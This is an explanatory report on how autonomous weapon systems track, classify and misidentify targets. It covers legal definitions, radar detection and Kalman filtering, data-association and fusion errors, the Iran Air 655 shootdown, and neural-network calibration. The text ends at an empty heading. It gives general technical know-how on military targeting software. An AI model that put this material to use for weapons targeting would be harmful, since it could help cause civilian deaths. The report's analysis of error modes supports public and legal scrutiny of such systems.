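# How an autonomous weapon system builds and updates its world model, and why errors in that model matter

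## What is a world model in an autonomous weapon?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. People build the weapon, decide where and when to activate it, and normally set the kind of object it may attack. A computer then picks the particular aircraft, truck or radar to attack, using a stored estimate of which objects are nearby, where they are, what they are, whose they are, and which places are off limits. This estimate is the weapon's world model.

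The world model matters because the computer relies on it alone. If the model places a missile launcher where a bus is standing, every later step, from aiming to detonation, can work perfectly and the weapon will still hit the bus. Soldiers also make this kind of mistake, when they misread what they see or use bad maps, but an autonomous weapon can attack without anyone checking the target again.

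Weapons of this kind predate the current wave of AI; radar-guided guns that find and fire on incoming missiles entered service around 1980. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) observes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that militaries have so far used such systems mostly against missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians, and expects machine learning to widen the range of both targets and locations. A weapon used over a town needs a much more detailed world model than a gun that covers open sea.

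### Which weapons count as autonomous

The most widely quoted definition comes from the US Department of Defense. Under its Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The full definition, reproduced in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that a person supervises and can override, provided they need no further input to attack. The 2012 version had "human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) drew attention to the removal of "human". The change is probably smaller than it looks, because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person, as Sari points out.

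The directive classifies weapons by the operator's role, however crude or advanced the technology, as the Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, has explained. A forty-year-old gun can qualify as autonomous while a new drone with image-recognition software does not. The directive classifies weapons as semi-autonomous if they are meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

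A United Nations Group of Governmental Experts (the GGE on LAWS) has debated these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. In September 2025 its chair's draft definition still had "select and engage", and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a week of argument over whether to add "identify". By December the chair had changed the wording to "identify, select, and engage" in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). Each added function narrows the definition, at least on a literal reading, because a weapon no longer fits if a person does the identifying.

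On 4 September 2026 the group adopted a final version by consensus. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the states' review conference in November did not agree to negotiate a treaty on it. The final text covers weapons and technological components that operate together and are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The American definition does not require loss of life. The word "capable" is also important. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair told delegates that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for, and that the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on purpose.

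The chair also distinguished between planners who pick out a particular enemy formation, and so choose a specific group of targets, and planners who name only a class of objects and leave the system to determine which members to attack. In the second case, the weapon stays within the definition. This distinction is close to the American one between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, and it is the one that matters most for the world model. Sari describes the usual arrangement, in which operators set a target profile in advance and the weapon compares its sensor data with that profile. Lawyers disagree about whether "selecting" includes the operator's choice of profile. In practice, the weapon needs a world model to find specific objects that fit the category the operator supplied.

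Unlike an autonomous weapon, a decision-support system proposes or ranks targets for people, who decide whether to attack. Sari gives three examples. The Pentagon's Project Maven runs image recognition on drone video and satellite pictures and marks objects for analysts. Before producing an alert, Israel's Habsora reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data, for instance to confirm that a flagged phone number is at a certain address. Lattice, from the American company Anduril, merges the output of many sensors into one picture of who is where. All three hold estimates of the world, which can be far more detailed than those aboard a weapon because a headquarters has more computing power and more data sources than a missile.

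Decision-support systems can make errors that look much the same as an autonomous weapon's, but at least one human decision comes between the software's output and any explosion. Sari warns that this decision can be reduced to confirming the output. A bad strike that followed a decision-support system's advice is therefore good evidence of how a world model goes wrong, but weaker evidence of what an autonomous weapon would have done next. A person had the chance to stop the strike and may have added mistakes of their own.

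### What the model contains

The world model stores a position, motion (speed and direction), type and allegiance for every object the weapon tracks. It also stores the weapon's position, the time, and a set of protected places, such as hospitals and schools, which are normally loaded before launch. Each of these values should include an uncertainty.

The weapon builds a running record of a single object, called a track, from successive sensor readings. The following invented example shows a track the model might hold at 14:32:11 for a vehicle on a country road.

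| Track 0417 | Stored value | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Position when last observed | 3.2 km north and 1.1 km east of the launch point | within 15 m, at 95% |
| Motion | 11 metres per second, heading east | ±2 metres per second |
| Type | missile launcher on a truck | launcher 0.82, goods truck 0.14, other 0.04 |
| Allegiance | hostile | 0.90, inferred from the area |
| Nearest protected place | clinic, 640 m away | list is nine days old |
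| Last observed | 14:32:07 | 4 seconds ago |

The rows depend on one another. In the four seconds since the last observation, the vehicle has travelled about 44 metres if it kept its speed, so the computer has to move its estimated position forward. The uncertainty about speed adds roughly another 8 metres of uncertainty about position (4 seconds times 2 metres per second). The 0.82 is a confidence score, the number that a classifier attaches to its answer. The record doesn't show whether vehicles with that score turn out to be launchers 82 times in 100.

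A camera or radar measures where an object is relative to the weapon. To put the object on a map, the computer adds that measurement to its estimate of the weapon's own position. If that estimate is 200 metres off, every object mapped this way shifts by the same 200 metres. The weapon may still steer straight into the vehicle, because steering by its own sensor needs only the relative measurement. But the clinic's map coordinates came from a database and don't shift with the error, so the clinic recorded as "640 m away" could really be 440 m away. A navigation fault can therefore make the check for protected places unreliable without affecting the weapon's aim.

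The record also has no row for anything the sensors did not detect. If three people are sitting in the shade behind the vehicle and no sensor detects them, the record is the same as it would be if nobody were there.

Parts of the world model can be held outside the weapon. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari objects to the phrase "operating together" in the UN wording. Earlier drafts required functional integration, which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, because the battery can fire without it. The chair maintained that the new phrase means the same thing. Sari doubts this because, in a network, one sensor may find a candidate target, a computer elsewhere may validate it and a third unit may fire, and these roles can change from one attack to the next. If they do, the world model has no fixed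 location either, and an error can enter at a station that nobody thought of as part of a weapon.

Machine-learning researchers also use "world model" to mean a program trained to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. This report does not use the term in that sense.

### How much three weapons model

Weapons need anywhere from very few to nearly all of the entries above. Useful examples across this range are an air-defence system that follows many aircraft, a loitering munition (a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target) and a drone that tracks a target its operator chose.

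| What the model holds | Air-defence system | Loitering munition searching for a listed type | Drone holding an operator's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | many, each with its own track | those it meets while searching | one |
| Type | judged from speed, course and radar return | compared with a stored profile | left to the operator |
| Allegiance | needed, since friendly aircraft share the sky | mostly presumed from the type and the area | left to the operator |
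| Protected places | few in the air, apart from airliner routes | search boundaries and any sites loaded beforehand | left to the operator |
| Own position | ship's navigation or a surveyed site | essential, to stay inside the area | hardly needed in the last seconds |

The autonomy of air-defence weapons is the best documented of the three. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy and more than twenty other states have adopted, searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks for a kill without operator input during the engagement, according to Sari. It is an autonomous weapon by the American definition even when a sailor supervises it. Its world model is fairly simple because it deals with the last stretch before impact and judges an object largely by whether and how fast it is closing on the ship. A larger system such as the US Navy's Aegis, which can follow more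 than a hundred aircraft, has the harder job of keeping track of which are airliners, friendly jets or attackers as their paths cross.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says that lethal autonomous weapons are "not yet in widespread development". This is a little odd, because the primer describes a system that identifies its target independently and destroys it without manual control, which seems to fit a Phalanx quite well. Presumably the primer is referring to newer, more mobile weapons. Claims about how common these weapons are depend heavily on which ones the speaker counts.

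The record is less clear for loitering munitions. Sari puts two Israeli models, the Harpy and the Harop, in the same group as the Phalanx. The Harpy circles and homes in on radar transmissions that match its stored list, so its world model may consist of little more than a direction, a signal type and a boundary. The Harop adds a camera, and its maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it as a weapon with an operator in the loop who can call off an attack. In May 2025 Pakistan's military announced that it had shot down 25 Harops launched by India. This shows that the Harop is in current use, but not whether operators chose each target or left the search to the seeker, which usually can't be determined from wreckage either.

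Drones that can track a chosen target have spread quickly in Ukraine. In July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon-funded order for 33,000 guidance kits for Ukrainian forces. A pilot marks a target on the video, and the kit then steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, counts this kind of terminal guidance among the functions that militaries have long automated. Under the directive, such a drone would be semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. Its world model can be as small as a patch of pixels and a guess at where the patch will be in the next frame. Even a model this small can be wrong, for example if the patch slides from a tank to a car passing in front of it. Under the UN's capability test, the drone's classification might also depend on its software, because a drone that can search for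 targets unaided could meet the definition even if its pilots usually choose them.

A smaller world model is not necessarily safer. The drone can work with a small model because a person has already assessed the target's type, allegiance and protected status. The Harpy's model is small because it omits most of these factors, which may be tolerable when the target is a military radar in a desert, but is much less so when the radar stands on an apartment block.

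### Five kinds of error

A world model can omit a real object, include one that doesn't exist, record an object's location, type or status incorrectly, or be out of date. Any of these errors can occur with the vehicle in track 0417.

The people in the shade behind the truck are missed objects, meaning that they are real but the model has no track for them. An invented object is the reverse, a track that matches no separate real object, perhaps created by a radar echo off a metal roof or by entering one vehicle twice. Missing an enemy launcher wastes an attacker's flight, but if the model misses the people behind the truck, even a well-written rule about sparing civilians cannot apply to them.

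A location error occurs when the world model records a real object at the wrong coordinates, because of a navigation fault, a measurement error or a database mistake. The weapon may then strike empty ground or whatever else is there.

If the world model records a goods truck as a launcher, the type is wrong. An error in status, which covers allegiance and legal protection, is often harder to catch because the type may be correct. The vehicle may be a launcher that belongs to the weapon's own side, or a truck of a model the enemy army uses that is carrying food for an aid agency. A camera cannot reliably detect allegiance or legal protection, so sharper images may not reduce status errors, although they help a good deal with identifying type.

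An out-of-date entry was correct when it was made but no longer is. For example, the launcher may have driven off and a tractor taken its place, or a clinic may have opened last week in a building that the nine-day-old list records as a warehouse. The clinic is also a case of wrong status, but distinguishing the two kinds of error is useful because their remedies differ. A fresh observation or a newer list can correct an old entry, but an entry that was wrong from the start will remain wrong after any update that copies it forward.

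The uncertainty column can help catch some errors more than others. Designers can write rules that make the computer hold fire when a track has a wide position circle, a low type score or an old timestamp. A wrong status triggers a warning only if someone recorded a doubt about it, and a missed object triggers none because it has no track on which to record a doubt.

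## How does the weapon turn sensor readings into a picture of moving objects?

The weapon's sensors first detect the vehicle in track 0417 as an echo, a patch of warm pixels or a radio signal. A single reading may be noise, and it usually doesn't show which way an object is moving. The computer has to separate readings of real objects from noise, match the readings that belong to the same object, and use them to correct its tracks, often several times a second. Engineers call this tracking. They developed most of the standard methods for radar between 1960 and the early 1980s, and many systems still use them.

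### What the sensors measure and miss

| Sensor | Measures | Often misses |
|---|---|---|
| Radar | distance, direction, and speed towards or away from the radar | objects behind hills or buildings, small plastic drones, vehicles driving across the beam |
| Camera | direction, shape and colour | distance, and anything in darkness, fog or smoke |
| Thermal imager | direction, and heat compared with the background | objects as warm as the ground behind them, people behind window glass |
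| Passive radio receiver | direction and type of a transmission | distance, and anything that isn't transmitting |

A radar sends out a pulse and times the echo. Radio waves travel 300 metres in a microsecond, so an echo that returns after 20 microseconds has made a 6 km round trip to an object 3 km away. A shift in the echo's frequency gives the object's speed along the line of sight. Radars that search for vehicles usually discard echoes with little or no shift, because most of those come from the ground. They can therefore miss a truck driving straight across the beam, since its echo has almost no shift either.

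Radars measure direction less precisely than distance. A half-degree error shifts the estimated position of an object 3 km away sideways by 26 metres. A camera with a 20-degree view spread over 1,000 pixels can place the same object to within about a metre sideways, but a single image doesn't give the distance, because a small truck nearby and a large one far away can fill the same pixels. The computer has to get the distance from another sensor, a map of the ground, or the way the view changes as the weapon moves.

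The absence of a signal is particularly hard to interpret with passive receivers. If a receiver picks up no radar signal from an aircraft, the aircraft may have no radar, may have switched it off, or may be transmitting too weakly for the receiver to detect.

Bad weather and cluttered surroundings make most of this worse. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) found that the performance of automatic target recognition, which dates from the 1970s, dropped rapidly in both conditions. Recognition software has improved a great deal since 2017, but it can't detect a vehicle that fog has hidden from the camera.

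### From a signal to a detection

Every sensor produces noise, so the computer usually sets a threshold and treats any signal above it as a detection. Raising the threshold lets in less noise but misses more real objects.

Take a radar that checks a million small patches of ground every second. If noise has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold in each patch, the radar will produce about one false detection a second. A standard textbook model covers an echo whose strength varies from scan to scan:

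P(detection) = P(false alarm)^(1/(1 + S))

Here S is the average strength of the echo divided by that of the noise. With S = 20, the radar detects a real vehicle on 52% of scans. If the designers lower the threshold until noise has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of crossing it in each patch, the detection rate rises to 64%, but the radar also produces about 100 false detections a second.

Many radars adjust the threshold to the surroundings. The computer measures the average signal in neighbouring patches and raises the threshold where that average is high, which keeps the number of false alarms fairly steady over rough ground or waves. But a truck's strong echo also raises the threshold around the truck, which can hide a person standing next to it.

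### Prediction and gating

Suppose the weapon already has a track for a vehicle on a straight road. In the last estimate, the vehicle was 1,000 metres along the road and moving at 15 metres per second. The computer predicts that it will be at 1,015 metres one second later.

The prediction is less certain than the estimate it started from. The old position might be off by 8 metres and the speed by 4 metres per second, which adds 4 metres of error over one second. The driver might also have braked or accelerated enough to add another 8 metres. These figures are standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. If the errors are independent, their squares add up to 64 + 16 + 64 = 144, so the standard deviation of the prediction is the square root of 144, or 12 metres.

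The sensor now reads 1,027 metres, with a standard deviation of 5 metres. Before using this detection, the computer checks whether it could plausibly come from the same vehicle. The reading differs from the prediction by 12 metres. Both are uncertain, so the computer adds the prediction's variance (144) to the reading's (25), which gives the difference a standard deviation of √169 = 13 metres. The 12-metre difference is only 0.92 standard deviations, so the detection could plausibly come from the same vehicle.

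A common rule is to accept any reading within three standard deviations of the prediction, which here means 39 metres either side. Engineers call this range, from 976 to 1,054 metres, the gate, and the reading of 1,027 falls well inside it. If the assumptions about error are right, the gate wrongly rejects about three in every thousand readings that do come from the vehicle. When the driver does something the motion model doesn't allow for, such as an emergency stop between two slow scans, the true reading can fall outside the gate. Designers can widen the gate to prevent this, but a wider gate also lets in more readings from nearby objects.

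### Data association

If there is only one vehicle and one detection, the matching is done. Suppose a second vehicle is driving ahead of the first, with a predicted position of 1,035 metres, and the sensor returns two detections, at 1,027 and 1,050 metres. Both detections are inside both vehicles' gates.

The simplest method matches the closest detection and prediction first. The detection at 1,027 metres is 8 metres from the front vehicle's predicted position and 12 metres from the rear one's, so the method assigns it to the front vehicle. That leaves the rear vehicle with the detection at 1,050 metres, which is 35 metres from its predicted position. The model now places the rear vehicle ahead of the front one.

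A better method compares complete sets of matches. If the errors follow a bell curve, the most likely set has the smallest sum of squared distances. Matching the closest pair first gives 8² + 35² = 1,289. Matching the 1,027 reading to the rear vehicle and the 1,050 reading to the front one gives 12² + 15² = 369, so the computer chooses that set.

Even the best set of matches can be wrong when objects are close together. Some trackers therefore blend the plausible detections, weighting each by its probability. This avoids sudden mistakes but can pull neighbouring tracks together. Others keep several possible matchings and use later scans to choose between them, which takes a lot of computing. Ten tracks and ten detections allow 3,628,800 complete matchings on a single scan, so the program has to discard most of them early, sometimes including the correct one.

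Many newer trackers, especially for video, use neural networks for some of these steps. A network can learn from labelled footage to match objects by appearance as well as position, so that a red car keeps its track after passing behind a lorry. This helps most when the objects look different, and much less with a column of identical army trucks or in conditions that the training footage didn't include. Many of these trackers still predict positions with the 1960 method described next.

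### The Kalman filter

Once the computer has matched the reading of 1,027 metres to the vehicle, it has to combine it with the prediction of 1,015. The usual tool is the Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. It takes a weighted average that favours the more certain of the two numbers. In one dimension it needs only three lines, where P is the variance (the squared standard deviation) of the prediction and R is that of the sensor:

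- Gain: K = P / (P + R) = 144 / 169 = 0.85
- New estimate: 1,015 + K × (1,027 − 1,015) = 1,025.2 metres
- New variance: (1 − K) × P = 21.3, which gives a standard deviation of 4.6 metres

The gain is the share of the difference between the reading and the prediction that the filter adds to the prediction. Here the sensor is more precise than the prediction, so the estimate moves 85% of the way to the reading. The new estimate is less uncertain than either the prediction (12 metres) or the reading (5 metres). A full tracker does the same with matrices and corrects speed and direction along with position.

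The formula for the new variance does not contain the reading. The standard deviation would be 4.6 metres whether the sensor had read 1,016 or 1,050, and even if the reading had come from a different vehicle. So when data association matches a reading to the wrong vehicle, the uncertainty shrinks just as it does when the match is right. A rule against firing on uncertain tracks won't catch this mistake.

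If no detection arrives, the computer skips the update and keeps predicting. After five seconds without a detection, the speed error of 4 metres per second has widened the gate to about 63 metres on either side, even with no allowance for braking. On a busy road, several other cars could be inside the gate, so the computer can assign the track to the wrong vehicle after the tracked car passes under a bridge or behind a row of trees.

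### Starting and dropping tracks

A detection that matches no track may be a new object or noise. Computers commonly start a provisional track and confirm it only if more detections follow, for example on three of five scans.

In the radar example above, a single detection doesn't show how fast the object is moving, so the computer has to search a wide area, say 10,000 patches, for the next one. Noise will put a false detection somewhere in that area on about 1% of scans. A false detection has about a 1 in 1,700 chance of becoming a confirmed track, while a real vehicle has a 71% chance of being confirmed within five scans of its first detection. If noise produced one false detection per second, the computer would confirm an object that doesn't exist about every 28 minutes.

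This assumes that noise is random. A metal roof that reflects the radar beam the same way on every scan will easily pass the test, and so will a wind turbine.

The computer also has to delete tracks when detections stop. If it deletes a track too early, it treats a vehicle that passes behind a building as a new object when it reappears, and loses the record of its type and allegiance. If it waits too long, it keeps an empty track whose growing gate may take in detections from a different object.

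### Combining several sensors

Most of the sensors' weaknesses differ, so it makes sense to combine their readings. For example, a radar can measure the distance to a vehicle and a camera its direction. Engineers call this sensor fusion, and it can include sensors on other ships, aircraft or drones, connected by a data link. Fusion improves the world model when the reports are aligned and describe the same object, but it also creates some errors that a single sensor would not make.

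Reports from different sensors line up only if the sensors' recorded positions, orientations and times are consistent with one another. If one radar's north reference is off by a degree, an aircraft 20 km away appears about 350 metres from where the other radar places it. If two clocks differ by a second, an airliner flying at 250 metres per second appears in two places 250 metres apart. (A related clock error caused a Patriot air-defence battery to miss a missile in 1991.) If the gap is large enough, the computer treats the two reports as separate objects and creates a track for each. The weapon may then count two attackers where there is one, or fire again at the leftover track after hitting the object.

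Two tracks can also swap identities. If a missile launcher and a bus pass under the same bridge, the computer may match the bus to the launcher's track when they come out. It then has both positions right to within a few metres but records the bus with the launcher's type and allegiance. Better position measurements won't reveal this error, so the computer has to check the type again after the vehicles separate.

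Double counting is harder to notice. Suppose a drone reports the reading of 1,027 metres, a command post passes it on, and it reaches the weapon twice by different routes. If the computer treats the copies as independent, the Kalman filter reduces the standard deviation from 4.6 metres to 3.4. Ten copies would reduce it to 1.6 metres, although the extra copies add no information and the real error is still about 5 metres. Reports of an object's identity can be double-counted in the same way, so three stations repeating one operator's guess can look like three confirmations. Designers can label each report with its origin, or use fusion formulas that don't assume independence, though these gain less from reports that really are independent.

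Some of these problems occurred together aboard the American cruiser USS Gettysburg, whose crew fired on friendly F/A-18 jets over the Red Sea. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, investigators found that the ship had lost its data link many times beforehand. They also found that identification friend or foe (IFF), a system that queries craft by radio so that friendly ones can identify themselves, gave stale returns and replies that did not match the shared tracks. Human operators handled the engagement, so it is evidence about faulty tracking, not about autonomous firing.

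### Iran Air Flight 655

The best-documented case of users believing something different from what their tracking system showed is much older. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system maintained the tracks, and Captain Will Rogers decided to fire. No autonomous weapon was involved. The ship's only working Phalanx gun was in automatic mode, but "hold fire" was on.

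The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, which served both military and civilian aircraft, and the airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The missile hit just over seven minutes after radar first detected the airliner. The Navy later recovered the computer's tapes, and the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared them with what the crew remembered.

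| Around the time of firing | Aegis recording | What crew members reported or recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | above 12,000 feet and climbing | about 7,800 feet and descending |
| Speed | about 380 knots | about 445 knots |
| IFF reply | code 6760, in the mode that airliners use | code 1100, in a military mode, earlier in the flight |

The crew did not all make the same mistakes. Several men remembered altitudes close to the recorded ones, at least until the last two minutes, and one jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning.

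#### The military code

The wrong IFF code probably came from a data-association error by a person. An operator selected the airliner's track as it left Bandar Abbas and looked for IFF replies on a separate device. The device accepted replies only from a certain range, and this range gate did not follow the selected track unless the operator moved it by hand. It stayed near the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The investigators concluded that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the reply, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface of the sea. The operator attached the reply to the airliner and announced an F-14.

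Aegis never made this match, and its own record for the track contained only the code 6760. The investigators recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the device's gate follow the selected track automatically, as the gate in an ordinary tracker does.

#### The descent that did not happen

The false altitude reports are harder to explain. Rogers and his senior officers watched large screens that could not show altitude, so they depended on operators who read it from smaller displays and called it out. According to US Department of Defense investigators, the operators' reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away.

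The investigators suspected stress. Navy medical experts suggested that one operator, already convinced that an F-14 was attacking, unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. The investigators also gave a more ordinary explanation: he may have read out the falling range and others took it for altitude, or he may have mixed up the two numbers himself. One man remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matches the airliner's real altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it, when it was falling into the sea.

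Another of Rogers's explanations concerns the track number. The Vincennes first shared the airliner over the data link as track 4474, while the frigate USS Sides reported it as 4131. Aegis matched both tracks to the same aircraft and kept 4131, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study* also describes. This fusion was correct and avoided a double track, but the software did not alert anyone to the change.

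In *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Dotterway (1992) described what Rogers believed happened next. Another American ship gave the free track number 4474 to a Navy A-6 attack jet over the Gulf of Oman, and a British ship passed that track into the Vincennes's network. When the airliner was 20 miles away, Rogers asked, "What is 4474 doing?" An operator typed in the number and read out the A-6's data, which showed it descending at 459 knots.

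There is good evidence that the number was reused. In the official timeline, a console called up track 4474 for five seconds at about this point and found an aircraft 110 nautical miles from the ship, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. Dotterway noticed that two crew members recalled speeds of 445 and 450 knots. The airliner never flew faster than 385 knots in the recorded data, so those speeds fit the A-6 better.

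The investigation nevertheless concluded that no track crossover had occurred, on the grounds that no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. That is true but does not rule out confusion over 4474.

The timing is a better objection. Aegis dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the recorded lookup, no later than about 06:53:45 GMT. The investigation places the first false reports of a descent shortly after that. Some crew members remembered a descent beginning 20 to 25 miles out, when the number was still in use, so a wrong answer to Rogers's question could have started the confusion. But that answer doesn't easily explain why an operator kept reporting lower altitudes for the airliner over the next half minute. The tapes can't settle this completely because they didn't record what the captain and two senior officers did at their consoles.

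Dotterway found that the data supported Rogers, but the analysis relies partly on interviews with him. To test for a second aircraft, it also excluded the recollections that matched the airliner and looked for a pattern in the rest. A descending line in what remained is weaker evidence because this step removed most of the memories that contradicted it. Rogers himself called the track number only one piece of the puzzle.

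Later accounts differ in how confidently they present this explanation. *The Vicennes incident*, another Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the swapped numbers as one possible explanation. Cox (2018), writing in *The Fog of War* as director of the Navy's history office, presents the swap as fact and says the computer reassigned the number, whereas Rogers blamed another ship. The evidence makes it almost certain that the number was reused, but not that the reuse affected the decision to fire.

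#### Would an autonomous weapon have fired?

The Sides had nearly the same data through the link. Its captain, David Carlson, told the U.S. Naval Institute that he saw a slow, climbing aircraft with no radar emissions and judged it harmless. When he heard that the crew of the Vincennes meant to shoot, he assumed that their more advanced ship gave them information he didn't have, and he did not pass on his doubts.

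An autonomous weapon would have taken altitude and speed directly from the track, so no operator could have misread them or misreported them over a noisy circuit. The US Department of Defense investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. This is a fair point in favour of automation, but it depends on how the weapon would have been programmed to respond to those data. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, argued in his endorsement of the report that without the F-14 label the aircraft would still have been "unidentified assumed hostile", and that the crew would probably have acted the same way. A weapon programmed to attack unidentified aircraft that approach and ignore warnings could have shot down the airliner even if it had tracked it accurately.

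Better tracking alone would also not have removed the doubt about what the aircraft was. The cruiser's radar operators could not judge an aircraft's size, and none of the three American ships involved picked up the Airbus's weather radar. The civilian IFF code suggested an airliner, but Iranian military aircraft had used the same mode.

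## How does it decide what an object is, and how often is it wrong?

A tracker can follow an object to within a few metres without any information about what it is. The type entry in track 0417 comes from a classifier, the part of the software that assigns each object to a class such as launcher, goods truck or bus. Some classifiers use rules that engineers write by hand, and others are neural networks trained on labelled images. One weapon can use both, for example a speed rule to pick out objects on radar and a neural network to analyse the camera picture.

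### Written rules

A written rule classifies an object by comparing its measurements with fixed limits. A ship's gun might classify an object as an incoming missile if it is flying below 300 metres and closing faster than 200 metres per second. This rule excludes an airliner at cruising height but not a friendly jet flying low and fast towards the ship, so the weapon must separately check whether the object is friendly.

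A munition that homes in on radars identifies them by applying rules to their transmissions. Suppose a rule accepts any frequency between 2.7 and 3.1 gigahertz. Some military radars use this band, but so do many airport radars and the navigation radars of large ships, so engineers must also specify details such as pulse length and the interval between pulses. Each extra condition excludes more civilian radars, but also more military radars whose settings differ from the stored profile.

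Anyone who has the rule can work out in advance which objects will satisfy it. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) contrasts older weapons such as the Harpy, which it describes as predictable because their tracking functions are simple, with newer ones that depend on machine learning. Predictability makes a weapon much easier to test, but a rule that wrongly matches an airport radar will do so every time.

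Rules work less well for pictures, because a truck looks different from every angle, and shadows, mud and cargo change its outline. Engineers spent decades writing rules to recognize objects in pictures, then largely switched to neural networks in the 2010s, when networks began to do much better.

### Neural networks

To a computer, a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 10,000 brightness values. A typical network multiplies these values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one raw score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the raw scores into confidence scores that add up to 1:

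confidence in class i = e^(raw score of i) / (sum of e^(raw score) over all classes)

Raw scores of 3.0 for launcher, 1.25 for goods truck and 0 for "other" give 0.82, 0.14 and 0.04, the values in track 0417.

The weights come from training. For each labelled image, the training program calculates a penalty, usually −ln(p), where p is the network's confidence in the correct label. The penalty is 0.20 if the vehicle really is a launcher and 1.97 if it is a goods truck. The program then changes every weight slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over many images.

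The network learns to identify launchers from labelled pictures, without being given a definition of a launcher. It can pick up any pattern that separates the labelled pictures, including patterns no engineer would have chosen. If most of the launcher photographs come from deserts, sandy ground in a new image may raise the network's score for "launcher".

The network also reproduces mistakes in the labels. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Project Maven, told The Wire China that the programme first asked military volunteers to label its images. Their work was inconsistent, and some were so frustrated that they wrote expletives on the pictures. The US agency that now oversees part of Maven has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

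### Objects outside the list

Suppose a network's only classes are launcher, goods truck and bus, and the camera is pointing at a combine harvester. No class fits, so the raw scores might all be low, say −5, −8 and −9. Softmax still divides a total of 1 among the three classes, and the launcher gets 0.94. Raw scores of 5, 2 and 1 would produce the same result, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The confidence score therefore doesn't show whether the object looked very much like a launcher or just looked even less like a truck or a bus.

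In a video of an October 2020 sales demonstration, an executive of a military sensor company boasted that its algorithm could distinguish military from civilian vehicles, according to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*. In the same video, the software marked a tree and a person walking through a car park as identical targets. The article doesn't explain why, and a forced choice from a short list is only one possible cause.

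Designers can give the network a way to abstain. The simplest is to add an "other" class, as in track 0417, and train it on harvesters, buses, trees and so on, though it may not work for objects unlike any of these. Many object detectors instead calculate a separate score for each class, so the software can leave an object unlabelled when every score is low. Designers can also measure how far an image lies from the training images in the network's internal calculations, or train several networks and abstain when they disagree. With any of these methods, the system can still mistake a harvester for a launcher if it happens to share a launcher's long, angular outline.

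The weapon also needs a threshold for acting on an answer. If p is the probability that the object is a real target, holding fire is the better choice on average unless

p > W / (W + M)

where W is the cost of attacking the wrong object and M is the cost of missing a real target. If a wrong attack is 99 times as bad as a missed launcher, the threshold is 99%, and the 82% in track 0417 is far too low. People have to choose the costs, and the formula assumes that a score of 0.99 really means 99%.

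After abstaining, the weapon can hold fire, look from another angle or refer the object to an operator.

Some newer detectors have no fixed list and search for whatever a user describes in words. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* that such detectors did poorly on aerial pictures, so they may not yet solve the harvester problem. General image-and-language models, including a version of Google's Gemini, also did poorly, even when asked only whether a picture contained a car. The likely cause is a shortage of aerial pictures in the training data, which developers can fix. General models have also improved quickly since the study, so the result may already be out of date.

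### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, testers group answers with similar confidence scores and count how many are correct. If 180 of 200 answers at about 90% confidence are correct, the classifier is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are correct, a weapon whose threshold allows it to act on those answers will accept three wrong ones for every right one.

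Neural networks are often overconfident, partly because of the penalty used to train them. Even after a network labels every training image correctly, training can still lower the penalty by pushing the network's confidence from 0.9 towards 1, without making it any better at recognising new images.

A common remedy is to divide the raw scores by a constant before applying softmax. Dividing the scores for track 0417 by 2 reduces the confidence in the label "launcher" from 0.82 to 0.61. Engineers choose the constant that makes confidence match accuracy on images they kept out of training. The order of the classes stays the same, so this can't correct a wrong label, but it can bring the label's confidence below the threshold for attack.

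Calibration is also an average, so it can hide poor performance in particular conditions. Suppose a classifier reports 90% confidence on a set of test images, five-sixths of them taken in sunshine and the rest in snow. If it is right on 99% of the sunny images and 45% of the snowy ones, it is right on 90% overall and looks perfectly calibrated, even though it is wrong more than half the time in snow.

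### Distribution shift

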